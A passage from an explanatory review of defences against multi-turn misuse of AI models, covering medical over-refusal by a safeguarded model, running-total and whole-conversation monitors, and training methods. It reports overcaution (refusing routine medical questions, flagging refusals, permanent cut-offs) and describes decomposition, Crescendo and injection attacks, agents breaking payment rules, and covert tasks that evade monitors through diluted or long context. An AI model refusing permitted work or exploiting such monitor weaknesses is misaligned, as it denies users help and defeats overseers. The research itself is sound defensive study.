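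Okonkwo and colleagues measured how this affected medical questions, scoring answers against a fixed key and counting refusals separately. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which asks about published research. It refused 99.4% of those in RareBench, which asks the model to suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the three sets.

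The refused questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly. When Fable 5 answered, it was right 96.6% of the time, at least as often as any of the others. Many of the RareBench refusals concerned children's inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection with weapons. When the researchers reworded the refused cases without the clinical setting, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

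Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish why. The refused material did not resemble the dangerous biology that Anthropic said its classifier looked for, so either the classifier blocked much more than its stated targets or another safeguard caused the refusals. The researchers ran each question only once. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks, also found substantial refusals of routine research, and attributes part of the problem to safeguards that respond more to a request's wording than to its biology. Such safeguards can refuse harmless work because of a suspicious word and miss a danger that the wording doesn't reveal.

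Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in August 2026, after these tests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. In a fallback, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic expected the greatest improvement on everyday health and educational questions.

Much of the burden still falls on professional biologists. Anthropic calls its safeguards for Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 "intentionally broad" in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They block a large fraction of dual-use questions in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic does not recommend either model for professional biology research. Blocked biology questions may go to Claude Opus 5.

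For a legitimate user, a weaker answer is usually better than none. An attacker gets the weaker answer too, so falling back from Fable to Opus withholds only the help that Opus can't give. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no fallbacks in their tests, probably because they used the API, where customers have to set up fallbacks themselves.

Fable 5 and 5.1 block requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques, such as writing malware or code that exploits a flaw, and pass them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the models can help with routine security tasks but warns users to expect frequent fallbacks. Defenders need some of the blocked techniques to find and test flaws in their own systems. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI, warns that broad restrictions could penalise "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws so that someone can fix them.

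*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for judging each request on several features that affect how much it would help attackers and defenders, rather than refusing whole topics. This should reduce unnecessary refusals, since many requests about hacking would give an attacker little help. But when the same answer would greatly help both sides, a provider cannot tell from these features which side is asking. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that providers block such requests by default and allow them for security researchers who have proved their identity.

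## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A request that is slightly more common among attackers than among ordinary users is almost no evidence that its sender is an attacker, but thirty such requests from one person can be strong evidence. A monitor that reads a whole conversation can use that evidence without account linkage, because all the requests are in one transcript.

### How weak evidence adds up

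Suppose, as before, that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that each request in a conversation is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. After n requests, the odds that the user is an attacker are

1.5ⁿ : 9,999.

The probability of an attack is therefore about 0.6% after 10 requests, 25% after 20 and 95% after 30. It first exceeds 50% at the 23rd request. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each request adds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the probability reaches 50% when the total reaches ln 9,999, or about 9.2.

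Real conversations give a monitor less evidence, partly because attackers also send ordinary requests. Suppose questions of a certain kind make up 30% of attackers' requests and 20% of ordinary users' requests. Each such question has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but every other request has a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, which lowers the total a little. An attacker's total then rises by only about 0.03 per request on average, so reaching even odds would take about 330 requests.

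Requests in one conversation are also rarely independent. A student writing an essay about poisons in Victorian novels may ask thirty questions about poison, all because of that essay. The first question or two may be weak evidence that she is an attacker, but the rest are what anyone writing that essay would ask next. A monitor that multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each question would put the probability that she is an attacker at 95%.

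### Keeping a running total

Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, comes from statistical quality control, where engineers use it to notice that a process has changed. In a conversation, the monitor gives turn i a score ℓᵢ, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and updates a total G:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0.

The monitor flags the conversation when G reaches a threshold. Suppose the detective novel chatbot scores questions about alibis at +1 and everything else at −0.5, and the threshold is 2. A reader makes two remarks about the weather, asks about an alibi, thanks the chatbot, then asks about two more alibis. G goes 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, and the monitor flags the conversation at the sixth message. Because G never drops below zero, the small talk at the start doesn't offset the later questions as it would in a plain sum, which would reach only 1.5.

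The rule requires scores that average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. If they do, a theorem by the statistician Gary Lorden guarantees that, when false alarms are rare, no other rule could detect the attack much sooner in the worst case. The example with 30% and 20% barely meets this condition, with an average score of about +0.03 for attackers and −0.03 for ordinary users.

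Pratap and colleagues tested whether real attacks meet the condition. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, 1,000 with each of six open models, and 2,526 ended with the model giving harmful help. The CUSUM monitor flagged 306 of these, a recall of 12.11%. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, or 15.1%, so it raised an alarm slightly less often when the attack had worked. Individual turns in successful attacks scored in the harmless range, which left the monitor with no elevated scores to accumulate.

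How often the monitor flagged a model's conversations also had little relation to how often that model gave harmful help. The monitor flagged 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4, which gave harmful help in 21.0% of them, but only 12.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1, which gave it in 75.7%.

The audit's published totals combine two scorers, a keyword search used on half the conversations and a language model used on the other half. A keyword search can't recognise a harmful purpose that the words don't show, so the language model may have done better than 12%. The 15.1% false-positive rate is odd because the audit counted a conversation as clean if the model had not given harmful help. The whole test consisted of decomposition attacks, so many of those 523 alarms were probably correct warnings about attacks that failed. The audit still shows that the scores it used contained almost no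 evidence about which attacks would succeed.

A CUSUM monitor can fail even if it scores each turn perfectly. In the detective novel example, the questions about the last train and the library key each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so each scores 0. The total stays at 0, although attackers are ten times as likely as ordinary readers to ask both. A running total can add up weak evidence from separate turns, but it misses evidence that exists only in the combination of turns.

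Accumulating scores across turns can also be unnecessary. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a filter against relationship manipulation in conversations with AI agents. The filter blocks a turn if the turn's own score or the cumulative score is too high. Using the cumulative score alone, the turn score alone or both gave nearly identical results, because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the threshold. The figures are approximate, since the researchers applied each rule to existing scores instead of running the conversations again. Accumulation seems to be useful mainly when individual turns are suspicious but not enough to block.

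### Judging the requests together

A monitor can reread all the requests each time a new one arrives, instead of adding up separate scores. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed using a language model to read the requests so far and estimate the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. The monitor stops the conversation if the estimate exceeds a threshold that the developers set on separate validation data. Unlike a running total, it could in principle detect that the questions about the train and the key are related.

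Chen and colleagues reported a defence success rate of 93% on their own benchmark, DecomposedHarm. They built it by splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking subtasks, and people checked the results. Its section on agents has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The benchmark labels the subtask at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, and a flag counts as correct at or before that subtask. A monitor that flags the first message of a harmful sequence therefore gets full credit.

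Pratap and colleagues presented their 12.11% as an audit of this monitor and contrasted it with the 93%. But the version they tested keeps a running total, which they added because Chen and colleagues' paper doesn't specify how to combine evidence from successive turns. The two figures also come from different attacks. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the subtasks in DecomposedHarm are individually more suspicious than the attacks in their own collection, which would make them easier to detect.

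Results from Pramod and colleagues support that suggestion. They turned the DecomposedHarm sequences into full agent transcripts and compared monitors on them, keeping the false-positive rate below 10%. A monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 78.4% of the attacks, while a sequential monitor that read the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 95.6%. The comparison may understate the value of context, because an agent's current message can mention what it did earlier.

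By contrast, when Sun and colleagues matched attackers' requests with ordinary requests for the same things, detectors that read one request at a time did no better than chance. No one has run a sequential monitor on both kinds of data, so it is hard to say how much the 0.96 would drop if ordinary users often asked for the same combinations.

A monitor that looks for a harmful purpose in the user's requests may also miss harm that comes from another source. Pramod and colleagues tested prompt injection, in which an agent follows malicious instructions in an email or web page it reads. The user's requests are innocent, and the sequential monitor's AUC fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. A version that read the same text but judged the agent's latest action had an AUC of 0.985 on injection and lost less than 0.01 on decomposition.

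### When more text hides the evidence

In the Bayesian example, a neutral message leaves the total unchanged. A classifier that scores a long text as a whole may produce something more like an average of the messages' scores, in which one suspicious message among nine neutral ones counts a tenth as much as it would alone.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a detector called GradSafe. The detector pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that pair would change the model's parameters. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and a reference direction from known harmful prompts. The researchers scored stretches of one or more consecutive user messages and gave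 each conversation the highest of these scores.

The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, and the harmless traffic was 2,000 real conversations with a similar spread of lengths from WildChat, a public collection. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| User messages scored together | AUC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 50.8% |
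| Two | 0.79 | 42.3% |
| Three | 0.76 | 40.0% |
| All | 0.74 | 32.0% |

Adding context made the detector worse, including in long conversations. When the user had sent seven or more messages, scoring them one at a time gave an AUC of 0.86, and scoring them together gave 0.74. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, in which each unrelated message pulls the gradient away from the harmful direction. When they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the full history worked best, but no setting had an AUC above 0.59. Dilution may therefore depend on the model, but the Qwen results were too close to chance to show whether it does.

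The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more. Against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, the three-message version had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 on the real ones. The threshold that worked best on the artificial conversations flagged 8.7% of the harmless ones there, but 90.9% of the real ones. Artificial chats about cooking and travel are polite and on topic, whereas real users get angry, ask about crimes and write violent fiction. The artificial conversations were also shorter than the attacks, which made the two easier to tell apart. Other tests of monitors, including DecomposedHarm, also use artificial harmless data, so their false-positive rates may be too low.

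Long transcripts cause trouble for language models used as monitors too. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, studied an agent that reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends and then pays them. In some transcripts the agent breaks a rule, for instance by paying the wrong person, and in matching transcripts it doesn't. The monitor reads the agent's actions and their results and rates its suspicion from 1 to 5. The researchers extended the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens with unrelated email and file searches, and measured the suspicion gap

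Δ = (mean score of rule-breaking transcripts) − (mean score of harmless ones).

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank as the transcripts grew and was near zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Past 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the harmless transcripts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. A company that set its threshold on short transcripts would see more false alarms as conversations grew longer.

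Yang and colleagues' remedy uses two models. The first reads the full transcript and, without judging anything, extracts a ledger of relevant facts, such as which payments the user asked for and which the agent made. The second sees only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

The ledger also helped with refusals. One kind of violation involved payments that were acceptable individually but broke a limit together. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read these transcripts as a monitor, it refused to rate 80% to 100% of them, depending on length, apparently because it took the question as a request for help with money laundering. Asking for a neutral record of the payments avoided the refusals, but the record sometimes gave the second model too little context to recognise the pattern as harmful,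 so that model gave low scores.

Yang and colleagues wrote a different extraction prompt for each of the four kinds of violation they tested, so the first model was always told which facts mattered. A provider monitoring ordinary users wouldn't know that in advance, and if the ledger left out the important detail, the second model couldn't detect the attack. The study also concerns agents that betray their users, but its main finding, that a monitor can lose track of the evidence in a long transcript, probably applies to users who misuse agents too.

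Pramod and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Arike and colleagues (2026) found that monitors often do better when they see less. Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) studied an agent that spread a covert task over several changes to a codebase. They found that giving monitors more history did not stop the attack, but a monitor that tracked growing suspicion did. A monitor needs information from the whole conversation, but it may work better with a short record of that information than with the full text.

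### Reading the answer with its question

The GradSafe tests covered only the user's messages, so that a provider could block a request before the model answered. When Sheta and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks with 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for three messages together. The attackers' messages looked no more harmful than ordinary chat, because in a Crescendo attack the model writes most of the harmful content.

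An answer can be just as uninformative by itself. If a reader asks the detective novel chatbot "Was it the gardener?" and it replies "Yes", the exchange reveals the murderer. A filter that checks only answers or only questions would miss this, because "Yes" is harmless alone and any reader might guess the gardener. This is the argument for the exchange classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2026 to replace classifiers that judged answers in isolation.

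A classifier that reads the whole conversation still has to be trained on conversations like the ones it will face, because adding context to its input does not by itself teach it how to use that context. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a classifier trained on single exchanges rated the same harmful answer as less harmful when the input included the preceding conversation. That classifier read a model's internal activations, and one that reads text may behave differently.

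Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combined all three sources of evidence in one system. One module scores the current request R from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation and decides whether it is heading towards harm. A third examines the model's previous answer and decides whether it could help someone do harm later. A decision module then computes a risk score,

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H,

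where H combines the judgements about the conversation and the previous answer. The bracket is 1 when the current request looks harmless (R = 1) and 0 when it looks as harmful as possible (R = 5). So the history matters most when the latest request looks innocent, which is when a per-request filter would let it through. If H were 2, a request scored at 1 would have a risk of 3, and a request scored at 4 would go up only to 4.5. When the risk rises over successive turns, the system adds a penalty. Depending on the final score, the model answers normally, answers under extra safety instructions or refuses. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

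The researchers tested THRD on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, against the X-Teaming attack. They compared it with two earlier defences, PROACT and SAGE, which they applied to each turn separately. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench tasks and the share of prompts that each system refused in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Harmless refused, Qwen | Harmless refused, Llama |
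|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 47.4% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 17.5% | 61.2% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 18.8% |

On Llama, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 26.1% when THRD ran without the module that reads the history, and to 17.1% without the module that reads the model's answers. With both removed, THRD checked only the current request, and 33.3% of attacks succeeded. THRD's first refusal came on the first turn in 18.0% of attacks on Qwen and 29.1% on Llama, and on the second turn in more than half.

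The order of the turns seems to matter less than their content. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before the module read it, the success rate of a different attack rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They interpret this as evidence that the module uses the order of the turns, but chance could explain differences this small.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Many false alarms came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. XSTest consists of single prompts, so it can't show how often THRD would cut off a long harmless conversation, which matters because its refusals are permanent. If each harmless message had a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, independently of the others, about 26% of harmless 30-message conversations would be cut off. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent refusal rule may be too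 conservative for general use. Removing it raised the attack success rate only from 1.6% to 5.2%, so a general chatbot might do better without it.

THRD is also slow. Its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single graphics card, mostly in the module that reads the history. Any monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each new message is slowed by repeated work. Over 30 equally long messages, it processes 465 messages' worth of text, compared with 30 for a monitor that reads each message once. A provider can avoid some of this repetition by storing intermediate results. The study did not test attacks designed to defeat THRD, which Ma and colleagues expect would succeed more often.

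A monitor can also warn the model instead of refusing on its behalf. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), a separate model, trained on human-labelled conversations, reads the dialogue and alerts the main model to a possible hidden purpose. The paper reports that this reduced the attack success rate by 51.2% while leaving the main model about as capable as before. A false warning does less harm than a false refusal because the main model can still answer, but the main model can also ignore a correct warning.

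THRD examines an answer only after the user has received it, and uses the result on the next turn. That may be too late if the answer contained the last thing the user needed. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that examines the answer before the user gets it. TurnGate looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the answer would give the user enough, together with everything earlier in the conversation, to do harm. In the notation used earlier for decomposition, it blocks the answer aₜ at the first turn t for which

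(conversation so far) ∪ aₜ ⊨ h.

A chatbot with a monitor that reads the whole conversation would tell the reader where the guests were and when the last train left, but not who owns the library key. The same test covers escalation, in which the last answer is forbidden even on its own.

To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of attacks that branch in different directions, harmless conversations that closely resemble them, and labels marking the first turn where an answer would enable harm. They report that TurnGate detects hidden harmful intent much better than existing monitors while refusing few harmless requests, and that it works on other subjects, attack methods and target models.

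A false alarm from such a monitor may do little harm, since an ordinary reader who happens to ask all three questions loses only one answer, not the whole conversation. But the right point to block depends on what the user already knows. A reader who knows the train times from the book needs only two answers from the chatbot, and the monitor cannot detect this. Like any check that holds back answers until it finishes, it also makes every user wait longer.

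### Flagging at the right moment

Most tests of monitors give credit for a flag anywhere in an attack. Pramod and colleagues argue that timing matters too, because nobody can recall data an agent has already sent out, and a monitor that stops users before they have done anything wrong makes the agent unusable. Their October 2026 benchmark contains about 6,200 agent transcripts, including attacks, harmless counterparts and cases in which the agent refuses. For each attack, it marks a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal.

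Suppose a company forbids its office agent to disclose anyone's salary. In a 70-message conversation, a user asks at message 10 who works in the Leeds office. At message 25 the agent says it will open a confidential pay file. At message 60 it says it will send a colleague's salary to the user, and at message 61 it does. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 61. A flag at message 10 is too early, since many people ask who works in an office, and a flag at message 65 is too late. Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that flags message 10 gets no credit for also flagging message 25. In the benchmark's decomposition attacks, the median harm window is 10 messages long.

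The table shows how four monitors perform on the decomposition attacks. All four run on Google's open model Gemma 4. The limit on the false-positive rate is again 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for the purpose of the tasks together | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
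| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The sequential monitor that judges the tasks together had the highest AUC and the highest recall, yet it placed its first flag in the window for only about 17% of attacks. The best monitor on this measure, in the last row, did so for about half. Much like Yang and colleagues' ledger, it uses one model to extract the relevant passages and another to score them. The 50% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the same transcripts they used to evaluate it. When they set thresholds on separate data, the share of first flags in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

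Nearly all the flags outside the window came too early. Pramod and colleagues read a sample of 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that were not directly harmful. In one case, nothing in the conversation up to that point was harmful.

Part of the sequential monitor's shortfall comes from how the window is defined. The window starts with a message from the agent, but this monitor also scores the user's messages, and it tended to flag the request just before the agent agreed to it. If the user asks for the pay file at message 24 and the agent agrees at message 25, a flag at message 24 counts as early, although it would still be useful to a company. With this corrected, the sequential monitor did about as well as the one that judges the agent's actions. Allowing a margin of four messages before the window raised the scores of the five monitors compared by 14 to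 27 points.

Many other flags came well before any harm. These early flags could also catch honest users, because a monitor that flags a conversation before anything harmful has happened must be relying on the subject or the preparation, and honest users share both. In the benchmark, such flags rarely fell on harmless transcripts because the researchers limited false alarms to 10%. The results of Sheta and colleagues suggest that real harmless conversations would be much harder to tell from attacks.

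The transcripts are artificial in other ways too. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated every tool. Language models also marked where the harm windows start, and two of them chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts they both labelled. Because the median window is 10 messages long, a disagreement of one or two messages about the start would change some verdicts but probably not the general finding that monitors flag too early.

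To see how monitors treat refusals, the researchers altered copies of the attacks so that the agent refuses the harmful request. In some copies, it refuses at the point where the harm window would have opened, so it never does anything harmful. Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most of the models tested. With every model but the smallest, the sequential monitor gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. It seems to respond to the mention of a harmful act rather than to whether the agent performs it.

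Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the monitor interrupts a conversation that was already safe. That is reasonable if a flag stops the conversation or sends it to a human reviewer, who would spend time on an attack the model had already refused. If the provider only records the flag, it may be useful, since a refused request for something harmful is much stronger evidence about a user's intent than an innocuous question, such as when the last train left.

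## Training models to track where a conversation is heading

Developers can train the model itself to consider where the conversation is heading before it answers, instead of leaving that judgement to an outside monitor. The model can then give a limited answer where a monitor might only block. Circuit breakers performed poorly against Crescendo, which suggests that training on single exchanges isn't a reliable way to teach a model to track a conversation.

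### Scoring a harmless and a harmful reading

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), short for Trajectory Aware Reasoning, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write an assessment, hidden from the user, before every reply. The model first lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, choosing from eleven types that include gradual escalation and task splitting. It then writes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the best case for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, answers in general terms at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

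In the detective novel example, a question about the setting would get a risk score of 1. If the reader's questions then narrowed from the guests to the gardener, both readings might get a 6 and the risk score would be 3. The chatbot would talk about the gardener without adding clues. If the reader then asked for a summary of the last chapter, any useful answer would name the murderer, so the risk score would be 4 and the chatbot would decline.

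The model rates the two readings separately because a single probability would be near 50% whether a conversation had strong evidence for both readings or hardly any evidence for either.

The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones, and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. Five automated methods, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, produced the attacks. The researchers split each attack conversation into one example per user message, so the model practised on the early turns as well as the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments the model had to learn. As a check, two graduate students independently labelled 200 examples. On the choice of action, they agreed with each other at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, and with Claude at 0.81 and 0.82.

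Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 12,500 assessments and replies. In the second, which used reinforcement learning, it wrote eight attempts at each of 5,700 examples, and training reinforced those that earned more reward. One part of the reward compares the model's risk score with Claude's. If d is the model's score minus Claude's, the reward is

+1 if d = 0, −0.2 if d = +1, −0.4 if d = −1, and −1 otherwise.

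Underestimating the risk by one point is therefore penalized twice as heavily as overestimating it by one point. A second part of the reward checks the list of manipulation signs. The third part counts for half of the total and mainly measures whether the reply suits the conversation, as judged by another small model. Refusing a harmless request is penalized as heavily as answering it with harmful content. The researchers also had to reward longer answers, because the model otherwise drifted towards short replies with almost no content, which could hardly be harmful.

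They tested the model on 120 harmful tasks that were not in its training data. The table compares it with the original model and with STAIR, an earlier defence that uses 50,000 examples, none of them multi-turn attacks, to train a model to reason about safety.

| Attack | In TRACE's training data | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Yes | 90.8% | 44.2% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
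| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Yes | 98.3% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| ICON | Yes | 86.7% | 69.2% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-door | No | 80.8% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| Analogy-based attack | No | 48.3% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% |

The same training lowered the average for Qwen3-8B, another small model, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

TRACE clearly helps against attacks outside its training data, but most of its lead over STAIR comes from the five attacks it trained on. On those five, the average attack success rate was 12.5% with TRACE and 35.2% with STAIR. On the two new attacks, the rates were 19.6% and 22.1%, a difference of six tasks out of 240, which could easily be chance.

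TRACE's advantage is stronger on harmless requests. The TRACE model fully answered 93.0% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, compared with 93.2% for the original model and 44.1% for STAIR. After the first stage of training, the TRACE model answered only 85.8%, so the second stage, which included the sensitive but harmless conversations, apparently reversed most of the drop. Across five tests of general reasoning and knowledge, the largest drop was 1.9 points, and one score rose by 6.7.

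The assessments make replies slower and more expensive. In ordinary conversations, the model wrote an average of 251 extra tokens per reply.

It is less certain that the model follows the course of a conversation. During attacks, it reported signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and in harmless conversations it almost never reported any. But an attacker's messages usually become more explicit as the attack goes on, so a model that looked only at the latest message might produce a similar rise. Shuffling or removing the earlier turns would test this better.

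### A decision before the reply

Safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's reply. Once a reply begins as though the model will comply, the rest tends to follow. Most researchers treat this as a weakness, but Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use it in *ShallowDefend* by having the model write an explicit decision at the point where the reply takes its direction.

Before each reply, the model writes one line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, and a second line with its decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards only the last turn of each training conversation, where the attacker asks for the forbidden content.

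The researchers compared two kinds of reward. In one, a separate classifier reads the conversation and gives the final reply 1 point if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. In this version, the model can also choose to redirect the user to something harmless, and refusing a harmless request counts as a failure. The other reward needs no judge. Because the researchers built every training conversation, they already know whether it is harmful, and a simple rule can check the decision line:

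reward = 1 if the decision matches the known label and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise.

Without the condition about empty replies, the model could get a full score on attacks by writing only "refuse". The researchers also had to cap the length of each reply, because the model had learned to use up its text allowance on the easy early turns and leave the hard ones unanswered.

Half of the training conversations were attacks from five multi-turn methods, and the other half were ordinary chats from a public collection. The table shows results for two models. "Safe" is the share of attack conversations that ended in a safe reply, so the attack success rate is the remainder. XSB, like XSTest, is a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and general ability is the average score on six tests.

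| Model | Safe, average of five test sets | Safe, human-written attacks | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 66.3 |
| Trained with the rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 66.8 |
| Trained with the judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 65.0 |
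| Trained with the rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 64.6 |
| Trained with the judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 64.7 |

The judge reward worked better on Llama and the rule reward on Qwen, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The rule did about as well as the judge overall, which is useful because judges are expensive and often disagree with one another.

Part of the gain came from the instructions alone. When the researchers told the original Qwen model, without further training, to assess and decide before replying, its safe rate rose from 46.1% to about 71%. The same instructions hardly helped Llama.

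The decision line seems to matter more than the assessment. When the researchers retrained the model without the decision line, safety fell on every test set, and the model did worse than the original on human-written attacks. Removing the assessment did less damage. The researchers also replaced the model's decision with their own. Forcing a refusal made even the untrained model safe every time. Forcing compliance made the untrained model much less safe, but the trained models remained much safer than it was, so training had changed the replies as well as the decision. Protection weakened against an attacker who could control part of the model's own output, a case the researchers exclude from their threat model.

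The training roughly doubled or more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts in most cases. With the rule as reward, Qwen refused 56.8% of XSB prompts, up from 15.6%. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as modest, and general ability scores barely moved. Refusals are a better guide to that loss, because the ability tests fed the model plain text outside the chat format and so never triggered the assessment. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the XSB figure suggests, because few of their requests sound dangerous, but people who work on sensitive subjects would notice the increase.

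TRACE started from the same Llama model as ShallowDefend but barely changed its refusals on XSTest. This is likely because TRACE trained on harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, while ShallowDefend's harmless data came from a general collection. Adding more of that general data reduced ShallowDefend's refusals only slightly.

### Which turns to train on

An escalation attack builds on the model's own earlier replies, so training the model to be careful mid-conversation should make the last request less likely to succeed.

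In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They took successful attacks and identified the intermediate turns that each attack needed to succeed. They then wrote safer replies for these turns and for the final, openly harmful turn, and trained the model to prefer those replies. They trained a second version of the model only on the final turns.

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | The paper's own attack | Average |
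|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final turns only | 17.61% | 1.26% | 10.06% | 9.64% |
| Final and intermediate turns | 15.72% | 1.89% | 9.43% | 9.01% |

Without either kind of training, the three attacks succeeded 47.17%, 51.57% and 87.84% of the time, an average of 62.2%. (The paper prints 58.63%, which doesn't match its three figures.) Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training on the final turns. The percentages are consistent with one attempt per attack at each of the paper's 159 HarmBench tasks. If so, training on the intermediate turns prevented three successes out of 477 attempts, and one of the three attacks succeeded slightly more often. The paper credits early intervention for the gain, but a difference this small is weak evidence for that. Training on the intermediate turns may have helped more with ability, since accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,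 was 35.6% with it and 32.0% without.

ShallowDefend found that spreading the reward over every turn made the model less safe. That reward was based on the outcome of the whole conversation, however, so a harmless early reply got credit or blame for what happened later. TRACE labels each turn separately, which is a fairer way to train on early turns, but its tests don't isolate the effect of these labels.

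It may not even be necessary to train on conversations. Another method with the name TRACE, unrelated to the first, uses only single harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that training on attack conversations covers only the strategies those conversations contain, whereas different strategies often end in similar harmful answers. Their method concentrates on the words that steer a reply. It gives each word of a safe reply a score r, which measures how much likelier the word is under the ordinary model than under a copy with its refusal behaviour removed. It then adds credit from later words:

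Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a reply is just "I cannot", with scores of 0.5 and 2, and λ is 0.9. Then "cannot" gets 2 and "I" gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, so the method emphasises the opening word that led to the refusal.

The researchers also derived a condition for this training to carry over to conversations. Let B be the risk that the original model would carry in the conversations attackers have with the trained one, and R the trained model's risk. Then

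R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L.

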